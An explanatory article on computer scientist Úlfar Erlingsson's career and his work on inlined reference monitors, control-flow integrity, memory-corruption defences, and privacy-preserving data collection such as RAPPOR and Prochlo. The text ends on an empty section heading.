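# Úlfar Erlingsson: career and work in software security and machine-learning privacy

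## Who is Úlfar Erlingsson, and where has he worked?

Úlfar Erlingsson is a computer scientist who works on software security and on data privacy in statistics and machine learning. He holds a doctorate from Cornell University, co-founded the browser-security company GreenBorder, and has worked at Microsoft Research, Reykjavík University, Google, Apple and the cloud-security company Lacework. His best-known joint inventions are control-flow integrity (2005), a protection that lets a running program jump only to destinations its source code allows, and RAPPOR (2014), a Google method in which browsers report randomized answers that are useful only when many are combined. He also co-wrote early studies of how language models memorize and leak their training data.

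Most of Erlingsson's work concerns either what a program may do while it runs or what a computation may reveal about the people whose data it uses. The main threat in the first area is memory corruption, and the standard measure of privacy in the second is differential privacy.

### Memory corruption and differential privacy

Memory corruption is a kind of bug, common in the programming languages C and C++, that lets an attacker overwrite data a program relies on. These languages don't check that a write to memory stays inside the intended object. Suppose a program sets aside 64 bytes for a user's name and copies in whatever arrives over the network. A longer name spills into the neighbouring memory, which may hold the address of the code the program should run next. If it does, an attacker can use the extra bytes to replace that address and control what the program does.

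Erlingsson (2025) wrote in *How to Secure Existing C and C++ Software without Memory Safety* that attackers can turn most bugs in C and C++ software into full control of the program, whereas only a few bugs in memory-safe software allow this. Languages such as Go and Rust are memory-safe because they rule out stray writes almost entirely. But based on history and published estimates, he thinks rewriting the foundations of server software in these languages will likely take a decade or more, so he has put much of his effort into protecting existing C and C++ programs.

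Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the output of a computation. A randomized computation M satisfies it if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and for every set S of possible outputs,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

P is the probability over the random noise in M. The left side is the chance that the output falls in S when M runs on D, and the right side bounds this chance in terms of the chance for D′. ε (epsilon) is the privacy loss, so a smaller ε means more privacy. δ (delta) is a small allowance for outcomes that break the e^ε bound, and designers normally keep it far below one divided by the number of people in the data. When ε and δ are both 0, the output does not depend on any one person's data.

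For example, if δ = 0 and ε = 0.69, then e^ε is about 2. A result that comes up 10% of the time without a person's record would come up between 5% and 20% of the time with it (the lower limit follows from swapping D and D′). Someone who sees the result can therefore draw only weak conclusions about whether the record was there. Under this guarantee, someone can still learn a general fact, such as a link between smoking and disease, and apply it to that person.

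### From Cornell to Google Cloud

Erlingsson published on other areas of computer science before security. dblp's *Úlfar Erlingsson*, his entry in the field's main bibliography, begins with two papers from 1996, one on an exact method for a standard linear algebra procedure and one on search trees. At Cornell he worked with Fred B. Schneider on inlined reference monitors, which are security checks written into a program's own code. His thesis on them is dated 2004, but he had taken other jobs well before then. *IRM enforcement of Java stack inspection* (Erlingsson and Schneider, 2000) lists his institution as deCODE genetics in Reykjavík. He was the company's director of privacy protection, according to O'Reilly's *Ulfar Erlingsson* (2019), a conference biography that lists his posts without dates. In 2001 he co-founded GreenBorder and was its chief technology officer until 2002.

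The exact dates of his time at Microsoft are hard to establish. In *How to Jump into the Cloud Security Space* (2022), a podcast interview by the cloud consultancy SADA, he recalled working on Windows XP Service Pack 2. Microsoft released that update in August 2004, so he was there by then. He also said he had helped give Windows address space layout randomization, a defense that places the parts of a program at unpredictable memory addresses. His papers on control-flow integrity began to appear in 2005. Before Google he was also an associate professor at Reykjavík University. dblp still listed that affiliation in November 2025, although it was years out of date.

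According to his contributor biography at Dark Reading, Úlfar Erlingsson spent ten years at Google, where he was a Senior Staff Research Scientist. He was still there in October 2019, so he would have joined around 2010. He told SADA that the Heartbleed bug, which became public in April 2014, came "soon after I joined Google", which suggests a later start. The earlier date is more likely, because in the same interview he counted himself among those who hardened Google's systems after 2009 and 2010. He led computer security research at Google, then moved to Google Brain, its deep-learning group, to work on the privacy and security of learned models.

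Accounts of his next job, at Apple, differ. Dark Reading gives his title as "Tech Lead and Manager of Privacy-protection Technologies", while the venture firm Contrary Research (2023) calls him Apple's "Head of Machine Learning". When Lacework announced him as chief architect in February 2021, it said he had led the development of privacy-preserving technologies for machine learning at Apple, and he told SADA that he had been in charge of privacy technologies. The privacy title is almost certainly right, and "Head of Machine Learning" looks like a garbled version of Lacework's description.

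The evidence for his return to Google is weaker. Only Contrary Research gives a date, January 2024, in a company profile that is dated 2023 but includes later events. Google Research's *Úlfar Erlingsson*, an undated staff profile, describes him as "currently focused on the security of Cloud software". He also worked on cloud security during his first stay, so that description alone does not prove he returned. But the profile lists his papers up to 2019, when he was working on deep learning, so a current focus on cloud security fits a second stay better.

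| Dates | Organization | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1990s to 2004 | Cornell University | Doctoral student (thesis dated 2004) |
| Around 2000 | deCODE genetics | Director of privacy protection |
| 2001–2002 | GreenBorder | Co-founder and chief technology officer |
| By 2004, end date unclear | Microsoft Research Silicon Valley | Researcher |
| Before Google, dates unclear | Reykjavík University | Associate professor |
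| About 2010 to 2019 or 2020 | Google | Head of computer security research, then research scientist at Google Brain |
| Until early 2021 | Apple | Tech lead and manager, privacy-protection technologies |
| February 2021 to January 2024 | Lacework | Chief architect |
| From January 2024 (reported) | Google | Security of cloud software |

### GreenBorder and the Chrome sandbox

The claim about GreenBorder in his biographies needs more care than the rest. GreenBorder sold software that isolated a web browser from the computer it ran on. Virus Bulletin's *Google buys into security* (2007) says the product set up a virtual session around the browser at launch, so that malicious downloads had no direct access to the operating system. Google completed its purchase of the company in mid-May 2007 and released Chrome in September 2008 with a built-in sandbox (a restricted environment that limits the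 damage from a successful attack).

Lacework later wrote that GreenBorder "provided the security foundations of the Chrome web browser". In the SADA interview, the host, who had worked at Lacework, called GreenBorder's technology the core of Chrome's sandboxing, and Erlingsson said much the same.

Accounts from 2008 do not support this. Virus Bulletin's *Google shows off in-house browser beta* (2008) reported only that people had speculated about a sandboxed browser ever since the purchase. Google's own account, Chromium Blog's *A new approach to browser security* (2008), credits the Chromium team with developing the sandbox. A Microsoft employee made the most technical comparison, in the blog post *on chromium and practical windows sandboxing* (2008). The blogger read Chrome's design paper and identified three Windows features: restricted tokens, which remove a process's privileges; job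 objects, which limit what it can do; and a separate desktop, which keeps it from sending messages to other programs' windows. David LeBlanc had described all three on a Microsoft blog in July 2007. The blogger doubted that any of this was GreenBorder's technology, but admitted to knowing "pretty much nothing about GreenBorder". In December 2008, Seltzer's column *Google Sandboxing Tries to Make Browsing Safer* treated Chrome's sandbox and GreenBorder's virtualization as separate Google projects. Seltzer had seen no news of GreenBorder since the sale.

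A description of Chrome's sandbox at its launch named several former GreenBorder employees, so people and experience probably carried over. But GreenBorder's virtual session around an entire browser is a different design from Chrome's stripped-down process for each tab. The statements that equate the two come from Erlingsson, his then employer and a former colleague, all more than twelve years after the event. GreenBorder may well have influenced Chrome, but there is no proof that its technology became the core of the sandbox. Erlingsson had also stepped down as GreenBorder's chief technology officer about five years before Google bought the company.

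### Collaborators and honors

Erlingsson has co-written almost all of his publications, apart from his thesis and a handful of lectures and essays. The table counts joint papers in dblp, excluding preprints.

| Collaborator | Joint papers | Years | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fred B. Schneider | 2 | 1999–2000 | Inlined reference monitors |
| Mihai Budiu | 8 | 2005–2012 | Control-flow integrity, large distributed systems |
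| Martín Abadi | 7 | 2005–2017 | Control-flow integrity, private machine learning |
| Nicolas Papernot | 4 | 2017–2021 | Private machine learning |
| Ilya Mironov | 4 | 2017–2019 | Private statistics and machine learning |
| Nicholas Carlini | 2 | 2019 and 2021 | Memorization in language models |

Erlingsson, Carlini and Papernot also wrote a 2019 preprint on outliers in machine-learning data. Abadi is the only collaborator named here who worked with Erlingsson on both software security and machine-learning privacy. Their five joint papers up to 2009 are about software protection, and their two from 2017 are about training models on private data. One of the 2017 papers introduced PATE, which trains a model from the noisy votes of other models trained on the private data.

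Two of Erlingsson's papers have won test-of-time awards from CCS, a leading academic conference on computer security, which gives them to papers from about a decade earlier. ACM SIGSAC's *ACM CCS The Test-of-Time Award* lists the control-flow integrity paper, by Abadi, Budiu, Erlingsson and Jay Ligatti, among the winners for 2015, and the RAPPOR paper, by Erlingsson, Vasyl Pihur and Aleksandra Korolova, as the winner for 2024. In 2023 PETS, the Privacy Enhancing Technologies Symposium, named *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* runner-up for its annual award. Carlini is the first of the paper's twelve authors and Erlingsson is the tenth. In 2021 Erlingsson chaired the IEEE Technical Committee on Security and Privacy, and Lacework said he had more than 30 issued US patents.

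### What he said about security at Lacework

Erlingsson has explained his general outlook most fully in two interviews from his time at Lacework, both with firms that had an interest in the company: its business partner SADA, and Sutter Hill Ventures, which had incubated it. In *Why I’m Here*, a post abridged from the Sutter Hill interview, he said that he came to security "by accident". He was a doctoral student working on reliable distributed computing in the mid-1990s, when the public began using the web and security problems appeared everywhere at once, including in his field.

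At Cornell he helped teach a security course and had to write an exercise for it, in which students used UNIX file permissions to build a suggestion box, a folder where anyone can add a note but nobody can read or overwrite other people's. He still recommends starting from small, concrete problems like this, and he distrusts the industry's jargon. He told SADA that security is like looking after a house, where the owner shuts every door and window nobody uses, puts locks on the others and decides who gets a key, and is ready to investigate when that fails. He thinks only the shutting and locking make anyone secure.

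It is hard to know which of a program's functions nobody uses, and Erlingsson thinks records of real use should settle the question. At Microsoft he noticed that the Windows Solitaire game loaded so much shared system code that it could have acted as a web server or a remote-access tool. Heartbleed was a larger example of the same problem. The flaw was in a "heartbeat" message in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and by his account practically nobody ever sent that message. Google's servers could still answer it because they ran the full library. He tried for a long time at Google to find and switch off such unused functions, but he says, "frankly, I didn't succeed". He needed usage data to build a good tool, but couldn't persuade people to hand over the data without already having one.

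He thought Lacework had escaped that trap, since it already had more than 100 customers, and their data, when he joined. He contrasted its method with writing rules to recognize known bad activity, the industry's dominant approach since the first antivirus products. Lacework's software instead groups a customer's short-lived cloud processes into stable components and maps which components normally communicate. It raises an alert when a component departs from the pattern, for example by reading from an unfamiliar storage location.

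He gave two accounts of why this should work in the cloud. In the Sutter Hill Ventures post, he said cloud companies are "actually quite similar", so lessons from one apply to the next, which was never true of old corporate data centers, each with its own mix of equipment. He told SADA that each customer's environment is unique and that Lacework learns what is normal for each. Both can be true if customers combine common building blocks in different ways, but then the method scales only to the extent that customers share those blocks.

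An obvious weakness of the approach is false alarms, because harmless software updates also change behavior. Erlingsson acknowledged that cloud services change constantly (he put Amazon's new services and features at 2,000 a year) and that most changes in a large organization are benign. He called telling these from the dangerous ones a "fundamental problem" that customers were struggling with. He described many successes in catching attacks but gave no error rates, so the interviews are better evidence of his views than of how well the product worked.

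His other reason for joining Lacework was that its funding of about $500 million gave it a chance to change the industry. He hoped to finish his career having "helped move security to a better place". He left fourteen months after that interview came out, based on the departure date Contrary Research gives.

Erlingsson does not discuss risks from AI beyond privacy and security in either interview or in his 2025 essay. In the essay, he mentions AI models once, as one of the tools attackers now have.

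## How did he propose to stop attackers from taking over programs?

Erlingsson's main proposal is to put security checks inside programs, so that a program halts just before it does something forbidden. He applied this idea to security rules in general in his doctoral research at Cornell. At Microsoft and Google, he used it against attackers who redirect a program by corrupting its memory.

### Inlined reference monitors

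A reference monitor checks a running program and halts it if its next step would break a security rule. Operating systems contain such monitors. When a program tries to open a file, control passes to the operating system, which first checks the program's permissions. Each handover takes time, and the operating system can check only the requests that reach it. It can't enforce a rule about how a browser's helper applications use the browser's own data if they access that data without going through the operating system.

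An inlined reference monitor avoids both problems because its checks are part of the program's own code. A tool called a rewriter adds them before the program runs. Erlingsson and Schneider (1999), in *SASI Enforcement of Security Policies*, described two prototypes, one for Intel x86 code and one for Java. In both, the user writes the security rule as a state machine, which consists of a set of states and the moves allowed in each. One of their examples forbids a program to send anything over the network once it has read a file:

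| State | Program reads a file | Program sends a message | Program does anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing read yet | Move to "File read" | Continue | Continue |
| File read | Continue | Halt | Continue |

The rewriter first places a copy of the state machine before every instruction, then deletes the parts that are irrelevant to that instruction. An instruction that adds two numbers neither reads a file nor sends a message, so the rewriter leaves nothing in front of it. In the Java version of this example, two small additions remain. The rewriter inserts code before each file read that sets a hidden variable to 1, and code before each network send that halts the program unless the variable is still 0.

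This works only if the program cannot change the hidden variable, jump past a check or alter its own code. Java's type rules already prevent most of that, but x86 code has no such protection, so the x86 prototype also checks memory writes and jumps. With those checks alone, three test programs took between 1.4 and 3.6 times as long to run. To save some time, the prototype relied on the compiler to keep certain addresses inside the program's stack, which Erlingsson and Schneider called "a questionable trade-off". Other researchers later showed that a program could exploit an assumption of this kind to write outside its permitted memory.

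Erlingsson and Schneider noted that a system at Berkeley had rewritten programs to monitor them starting in 1969, and that later tools used the technique to confine a program to its own region of memory. Erlingsson and Schneider extended it to any rule that a state machine can express. Vanoverberghe and Piessens, in *A Caller-Side Inline Reference Monitor for an Object-Oriented Intermediate Language*, credit them with pioneering the inlined approach.

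Erlingsson and Schneider did not think either prototype could become a practical tool. The prototypes' state machines could not store text, so even a rule that several operations must use the same file name was awkward to write. x86 code also does not mark functions explicitly, so a rule's author had to recognize function calls from patterns of instructions. The two therefore concentrated on Java. In their 2000 paper, they used inlined monitors to enforce stack inspection, Java's own access rule, which allows or denies a sensitive operation based on the chain of calls behind it. One of their two versions was competitive in speed with Java's less flexible built-in mechanism.

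Some rules are beyond any monitor, because a monitor sees only one run of a program, and only up to the present. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out precisely which rules monitors can enforce, and Schneider, Morrisett and Harper, in *A Language-Based Approach to Security*, restated the result. Let Γ be the set of runs that a rule allows. A monitor can enforce the rule only if, for every run σ,

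σ ∉ Γ ⇒ there is a step i such that σ[..i]τ ∉ Γ for every continuation τ

Here σ[..i] means the first i steps of σ. Every forbidden run must therefore reach a point after which no further steps could make it acceptable, and the monitor has to halt the program by then. The rule against sending after reading meets this condition, but a rule that every user must eventually get access to a printer does not, because a user could still get access after any wait, however long.

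Secrecy rules fail for a different reason. Whether a message reveals a secret depends on what the program would have sent in other runs, where the secret was different. The rule against sending after reading is a crude substitute that prevents leaks over the network by blocking every later message, including harmless ones.

### Control-flow integrity

Memory corruption can let an attacker defeat an inlined monitor by jumping past its checks. Control-flow integrity (CFI) prevents such jumps. It also stops a more common kind of attack, in which the attacker redirects the program to code elsewhere in its memory that is useful to the attacker. *Control-Flow Integrity* (Abadi, Budiu and colleagues, 2005) introduced the method with a working version for Windows.

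Most jumps in a program have a fixed destination written into the code. The danger lies in computed jumps, for which the program looks up the destination as it runs. A function's return to its caller is one example, and a call through a stored pointer is another. CFI deals with them in three steps:

1. Before the program runs, a tool analyzes it and works out which destinations each computed jump may have.
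2. The tool marks each destination with an identifier, such as a 32-bit number, in the code itself. Destinations that the same jumps can reach share an identifier.
3. The tool inserts a check before each computed jump. If the destination does not carry the expected identifier, the program halts.

The paper's example is a program that sorts one list in ascending order and another in descending order. It calls the same sorting function twice, each time with a pointer to a different comparison function. The tool marks the start of both comparison functions with the number 17, and the sorting function checks for 17 before it follows the pointer. If an attacker has overwritten the pointer with the address of unmarked code, the check fails.

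The sorting function can also return to two places in the program that called it. Both are marked with the number 55, so an attacker could make the function return to the wrong one. To prevent this, Abadi and colleagues added a shadow stack, a protected second record of where each function should return.

CFI is meant to hold even against an attacker who can rewrite all of the program's data at any moment. It depends on three conditions: the identifiers appear nowhere else in the code, the program cannot modify its code, and it cannot run data as code. The team proved that the method works on a simplified model of a processor, with the attacker represented as one extra kind of step:

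(Mc | Md, R, pc) → (Mc | Md′, R, pc)

Mc is the program's code, Md its data, R the contents of the processor's registers, and pc the position of the next instruction. The attacker can replace Md with any Md′ and, under the full rule, change most registers, but cannot change Mc or pc. The proof shows that the program still never leaves its permitted paths. The model omits some features of real systems, including threads and libraries loaded while the program runs.

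On a standard set of benchmarks, programs with CFI took 16% longer to run on average, with a range from 0 to 45%. The average was 21% with the shadow stack, which replaces the checks on returns. The team also studied well-known attacks by hand and found that CFI would have stopped the Blaster and Slammer worms but not Nimda, which caused software to launch a dangerous program without any irregular jump.

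CFI also made inlined monitors faster. On one benchmark, the memory checks in the 1999 x86 prototype had added 260% to the running time. Comparable checks built on CFI added 22%, although the team did some of the rewriting for the CFI version by hand.

When the paper won its test-of-time award, Jay Ligatti explained who had contributed what in a statement for the University of South Florida's notice, *ACM Test of Time award recipient* (2015). By his account, he had the idea of marking jump destinations in 2003, designed CFI's central mechanism and proved it sound for a model machine. He credited Erlingsson, Abadi and Budiu with the implementation, the experiments and the writing, and wrote that they "deserve all the credit for making the theoretical design practical".

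### From prototype to compilers

The 2005 version modified compiled Windows programs. To be widely used, CFI had to be built into the compilers developers already used. Tice, Roeder and colleagues (2014) added it to GCC and LLVM, two of the main compilers for C and C++, in *Enforcing Forward-Edge Control-Flow Integrity in GCC & LLVM*. Erlingsson was one of the seven authors, six of whom worked at Google.

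Erlingsson and his colleagues protected calls through pointers but left returns to other defenses. Compilers already guarded return addresses fairly well, so attackers had turned to pointers stored elsewhere in memory. They often targeted virtual calls in C++, which rely on a pointer in each object to a table of its functions. An attacker who overwrites that pointer can substitute a false table. Virtual calls made up 91.8% of the indirect calls in Chrome. Before each virtual call, the GCC version checks that the pointer leads to the table of the expected class or one of its descendants.

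Much of the difficulty was ordinary software engineering. Large programs load libraries as they run, and a new library can add new classes, so the compiler cannot know every valid table in advance. The GCC version builds its lists of valid tables when the program starts and extends them when a library loads. In Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, a list was sometimes split into several incomplete pieces, so the browser halted on valid calls. The team had to redesign how the program tracked the lists.

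The finished tools protected between 95% and 99.8% of indirect function calls and slowed programs by 1% to 8.7%. In the 2005 design, a separate checker could verify the finished program. Tice and colleagues gave up this advantage, so their versions require trust in the compiler. They knew of no attack that would justify removing that requirement.

Erlingsson noted in his essay on C and C++ that Windows 10, Android and Chrome all enforced some form of CFI by March 2025. Houy, Kreyssig and colleagues (2025) found that many other developers lacked guidance on applying CFI to real software, and wrote a guide to which of LLVM's CFI variants address which kinds of bug.

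### Attacks within the permitted jumps

CFI does nothing against an attacker who keeps to the permitted jumps, as its inventors acknowledged in 2005. Ten years later, in *Control-Flow Bending*, Carlini, Barresi and colleagues studied how much harm such an attacker could do. (Nicholas Carlini later worked with Erlingsson on memorization in language models.) They tested six real programs under the strictest fixed set of permitted jumps that would still let each program work, and found that powerful attacks remained possible in five. Adding a shadow stack stopped the attacker from running arbitrary code in three of the six. They concluded that CFI may not be a reliable defense against memory corruption and that it needs a shadow stack.

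These results don't contradict the successes reported in 2005, because the attacks that CFI stopped then all relied on a forbidden jump. But they show that attackers can adapt, even to a version of CFI more precise than the 2005 prototype, which let any call through a pointer reach every function whose address appeared as a value in the program. The results also suggest that the 2014 compiler versions are incomplete on their own, since they leave returns to other defenses.

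### Four protections for existing C and C++ programs

In his 2025 essay, Erlingsson proposes that compilers apply CFI together with three other protections. The goal is to prevent most remote code execution, in which an attacker elsewhere on a network gains complete control of a program. He chose methods that were already used at scale somewhere and need little or no work on each application.

| Protection | How it works | Where developers can find it |
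|---|---|---|
| Stack integrity | Moves data that pointers can reach away from return addresses and other local data, so that stray writes miss them | LLVM compiler |
| Control-flow integrity | Lets a call through a pointer reach only the start of a function of the right type | Windows 10, Android, Chrome |
| Heap integrity | Divides the heap, where programs keep objects they create as they run, into separate regions, so that attackers struggle to aim a bug at a chosen object | Chrome, iOS, macOS |
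| Pointer integrity | Scrambles pointers with secret numbers, so that attackers can't forge useful ones | Apple software |

An attacker can still corrupt data under this scheme, but the program should keep running as a proper sequence of function calls with intact arguments and local variables. Stack integrity supplies what Carlini and colleagues found missing from CFI alone. Erlingsson now also recommends secrets as an extra layer on top of the other three protections. This is a change of emphasis for him, because in 2005 Abadi and colleagues criticized defenses that depend on secrets, which a lucky or determined attacker may discover.

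His evidence that the combination works comes from Apple, where he worked until early 2021. Apple has used these defenses since 2019. According to Erlingsson, remote code execution attacks on its client software have since fallen significantly, partly as a result, and the market price of such attacks has risen sharply. This is encouraging, but he gives no figures and does not separate the effect of the four protections from that of Apple's other security work. Apple also relies on special ARM hardware to check pointers, while Erlingsson proposes software protections that need no special hardware. The servers he is most worried about also run different software from phones and laptops.

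He concedes that the protections will sometimes fail. Some programs contain an interpreter, which carries out instructions it receives as data, as a browser does with JavaScript. An attacker who corrupts those instructions may gain control without causing any irregular jump in the program itself. Erlingsson expects researchers to find such gaps quickly and developers to repair them, for example by putting an interpreter's inputs in a separate region of memory.

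Erlingsson's claims for heap integrity have drawn the most specific criticism. He claimed that fine enough partitioning of the heap defeats nearly all targeted corruption, including by overflows. The Hacker News commenter pizlonator, who wrote the partitioned heap for the browser engine WebKit, thinks he overestimates the benefit. In this developer's experience, separating objects by type mostly neutralizes bugs in which a program uses an object after discarding it, and does nothing else. The developer says an attacker with a heap overflow can still control the layout of memory.

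The protections' overhead is also in dispute. Erlingsson describes all four as having little overhead, though he acknowledges that finer partitions use more resources. When pizlonator tried to partition every allocation in WebKit, memory use at least doubled and programs slowed substantially, which suggests that the strongest version of heap integrity can't have low overhead.

Erlingsson agrees that the foundations of server software must move to memory-safe languages for high assurance, and cites 2023 guidance from US security agencies and their foreign counterparts. He does not present the four protections as a replacement for these languages, but argues for them because the move will take a long time.

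*Fil-C* (Alden, 2025) describes another, newer way to avoid the wait: a version of C and C++ that aims to make existing code memory-safe without changes. It can already compile a complete set of Linux user programs, although the more complex ones need some modification. The project is young and has one active contributor, so it does not yet weaken Erlingsson's argument for using established compilers.

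### Permitting only what a program has done before

CFI and the other three protections restrict a program to the behavior its programmers wrote. They do not help when the programmers made a logic error, or when a program includes powerful functions that its users never need. For these cases, Erlingsson (2016) proposed in *Data-driven Software Security* to allow a program to do only what it has commonly done in the past, unless someone gives it special permission.

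He defined an "empirical program" as a program's code together with a record of all its runs. The record needs to cover only events that matter for security, such as system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system. In the simplest version, the program may make only system calls that appear in the record at least k times, where k is small and can be 1. This would keep Windows Solitaire off the network, which the game never uses. With a record of message sizes, the same approach would have stopped attacks on the Heartbleed bug, because they relied on "heartbeat" messages with huge payloads that never occur naturally.

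Erlingsson reported that one large service at Google used fewer than 80 of Linux's 300 or more system calls in its first 200 seconds, and very few once it had finished starting up. It never used the keyctl call, so a policy based on the calls it had used would have blocked a Linux attack that depended on keyctl.

Older systems for detecting unusual behavior learned from a sample of runs, and they raised many false alarms because software has many rare but legitimate behaviors. Erlingsson proposed recording every run, including those during development and testing. Some code, such as end-of-year processing in business software, might not be used until long after release, but he hoped that tests would have covered it. He suggested that if even the tests had never triggered some behavior, one could reasonably treat it as a bug and stop the program.

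The method would help new software little, because enforcement has to wait until the record stabilizes. Attackers might also fake many runs to make malicious behavior look normal. Erlingsson thought this could be devastating on the open internet but manageable in a data center, where the operator can control which machines contribute to the record. He wrote that many of the mechanisms Google had built along these lines were experimental, but some were in significant use.

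Collecting such records from people's own computers raises a privacy problem, because they partly reveal what the user does. Erlingsson proposed collecting the data with RAPPOR, in which each computer would give a randomized yes-or-no answer about whether a program had used a particular system call.

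## How did he gather statistics without exposing individual users?

Erlingsson wanted people's computers to send randomized yes-or-no answers, an idea from a 1960s survey technique called randomized response. Each person secretly flips a coin before answering a sensitive question. On heads, they tell the truth. On tails, they flip again and answer "Yes" for heads and "No" for tails, whatever the truth is. People therefore give their true answer 75% of the time, and nobody can tell whether a particular "Yes" is real.

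Suppose the true answer is yes for 1,000 out of 10,000 people. About 750 of them say yes, as do about 2,250 of the other 9,000, which makes 3,000 people, or 30%. The second coin accounts for 25 percentage points of that, and only half of the people answered truthfully, so the surveyor subtracts 25% and doubles the remaining 5% to get 10%. Because the coin flips are random, the estimate of 1,000 is typically off by about 90 people.

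A person whose true answer is yes is three times as likely to say yes as a person whose true answer is no (75% against 25%), so the privacy loss is ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. This is local differential privacy, in which each user's device adds noise before sending anything. It protects people even if the collector publishes every report. Central differential privacy, in which a trusted party collects the real data and adds noise to the results, needs much less noise because that party can add it once to a total instead of once per person.

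Repeating the survey removes the protection. Each "Yes" triples the odds that the true answer is yes, and each "No" divides them by three. If someone answers 100 times and says yes 75 times, the odds rise by a factor of 3⁵⁰, more than 10²³. Software often sends reports every day, so plain randomized response would soon reveal users' true answers.

### RAPPOR

Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova (2014), in *RAPPOR*, got around this by randomizing each answer twice and storing the result of the first round. Their method also handles text, such as web addresses, which has too many possible values for a separate yes-or-no question about each. It has four steps:

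1. The browser turns the value into a Bloom filter, a row of bits that all start at 0. Each of h hash functions (formulas that turn any text into a seemingly random number) picks a position in the row, and the browser sets that bit to 1. With 128 bits and two hash functions, one web address might set bits 17 and 90. Another address may set some of the same bits.
2. The browser keeps each bit with probability 1 − f and otherwise replaces it with a fair coin flip. It stores this noisy row permanently and uses it for every later report on the same value.
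3. For each report, the browser randomizes the stored row again. It sends a 1 with probability q where the stored bit is 1, and with probability p where the stored bit is 0.
4. The server counts the 1s in each position and corrects the counts for the noise. It then uses regression to estimate which values from a list of candidates best explain the corrected counts, and how common each one is.

If c of N reports have a 1 in some position, the server estimates the number of users whose original bit was 1 as

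t = (c − (p + f(q − p)/2) · N) / ((1 − f)(q − p))

The amount subtracted from c is the number of 1s that noise alone would produce. RAPPOR also divides users into cohorts with different hash functions so that it can tell apart values that share bits, since two addresses that collide in one cohort are unlikely to collide in all of them.

An attacker who averages many reports from one user can recover only the stored row, which is itself noisy, rather than the true value. The second round of noise prevents anyone from using the stored row as a serial number to track the user.

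The privacy loss from the permanent step, even for an attacker who learns the entire stored row, is at most

ε = 2h · ln((1 − f/2)/(f/2))

Two values can differ in at most 2h bits, because each sets h of them. A stored bit matches the original with probability 1 − f/2 and differs from it with probability f/2, so each differing bit can change the odds by a factor of at most (1 − f/2)/(f/2). For h = 2 and f = 1/2, that factor is 3, and the privacy loss is at most 4 · ln 3, or about 4.39. A stored row can therefore be up to 81 times as likely under one value as under another. This is a weak guarantee, but more reports on the same value can't weaken it further. A single report has a smaller privacy loss, about 1.07 with q = 0.75 and p = 0.5.

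The permanent bound applies to a value that stays the same. Erlingsson and his co-authors warned that a series of related values can reveal much more, and gave the extreme case of asking users every day for their age in days. A person with several devices also creates several stored rows, each revealing a little more.

### What Chrome could and could not learn

In Google's *Learning statistics with privacy, aided by the flip of a coin* (2014), Erlingsson announced that Chrome was testing RAPPOR to learn how unwanted software hijacks users' settings. Fanti, Pihur and Erlingsson (2016) called RAPPOR the first locally private mechanism in real-world use.

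Malicious software often changes a browser's homepage, so the Chrome team collected homepage addresses from about 14 million users a day, all of whom had agreed to send usage statistics. The team used more noise than in the example above (f = 0.75), which lowers the permanent bound to about 2.04 and the loss from one report to about 0.53. They tested 8,616 candidate addresses and found 31 unexpected ones. Fewer than 0.5% of the candidates gave a clear enough signal to be detected, but those few accounted for about 85% of homepages.

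RAPPOR could detect a homepage address only if more than about 14,000 of the 14 million users had it, so it would have missed a hijacker who had changed the homepages of 10,000 of them.

Local noise makes this hard to avoid. In the simplest version of RAPPOR, with q = 0.75 and p = 0.5, the typical error in a count is about 2√N. It grows with the number of reports, though more slowly than the counts themselves, so finding a value that is ten times rarer takes a hundred times as many reports:

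| Share of users with the value | Reports needed to detect it |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1 million |
| 0.1% | 100 million |
| 0.01% | 10 billion |

*Prochlo* (Bittau, Erlingsson and colleagues, 2017) described three years of experience with RAPPOR in Chrome. Dozens of engineers had used it for hundreds of purposes, and it had processed up to billions of reports a day. In a substantial fraction of cases, however, developers got no useful signal from it. They also could not inspect individual records or use their usual database tools. The team estimated that one plausible task, finding out which of 100 system functions each of 1,000 applications used, would require reports from a trillion users.

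Chrome no longer uses RAPPOR. In *Remove RAPPOR stat collecting code*, Kochi (2018) deleted the code that used RAPPOR to measure two web features, because Chrome had moved those measurements to another system, URL-Keyed Metrics. *Remove Rappor docs*, a later change to Chromium's website, says that RAPPOR "no longer exists in Chromium". Neither change mentions RAPPOR's accuracy, but the developers' frustration in 2017 probably contributed to its removal.

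### Prochlo

Prochlo needs less noise than RAPPOR because it places an intermediary between users and the people who study their data. Each report passes through three stages:

- **Encoder.** Software on the user's device removes identifying details and can split the data into fragments or add noise. It labels each report with a crowd, such as the application that the report concerns, and encrypts it in two layers.
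- **Shuffler.** A separate service removes the outer layer of encryption, strips out internet addresses and arrival times, and collects reports for perhaps a day. It discards crowds that are too small and forwards the rest in random order.
- **Analyzer.** The analyzer removes the inner layer and stores the reports in an ordinary database.

A fixed minimum crowd size could reveal whether a particular person had pushed a crowd over the limit. So in most of the team's experiments, the shuffler first dropped a random number of reports from each crowd, about ten on average, then discarded any crowd with fewer than 20 left.

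The encoder can also encrypt a value with a key derived from the value itself and attach one piece of that key to each report. The analyzer can read the value only after collecting enough pieces, for example 20, from different reports. A string that only one person has, such as a private key, stays secret even if the shuffler and analyzer work together, as long as nobody can guess it.

The team compared Prochlo with RAPPOR on real Chrome data about how users responded when web pages asked for access to their location, notifications or microphone. The task was to find every page on which users had granted, denied, dismissed or ignored such a request at least 100 times. RAPPOR recovered no more than a few dozen pages in total. Prochlo found 5,850 pages where users had granted access to their location, and 11,020 where they had ignored a request to send notifications. Prochlo's central privacy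 loss was ε = 1.2 with δ = 10⁻⁷.

The improvement is large, but the two guarantees protect against different attackers. RAPPOR's holds even if everyone who handles the data is dishonest, whereas Prochlo's depends on who is compromised:

| Attackers control | What they can learn |
|---|---|
| The analyzer | The contents of anonymous reports from large enough crowds |
| The shuffler | When and from which internet address each report came, and usually its crowd, but not its contents |
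| Both | Who sent what, unless the encoder added protection of its own |

Bittau and colleagues suggested having an independent organization run the shuffler, or dividing its work between two parties. They also built a version on Intel's SGX, a processor feature that hides a program's memory from the machine's owner. Users' software can then check which shuffling program is running, even in the analyst's own data center. SGX offered only 92 MB of private memory at the time, so the team invented a shuffling algorithm that handled 10 million records in about 12 minutes. The comparison with RAPPOR used shufflers without this protection.

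### Amplification by shuffling

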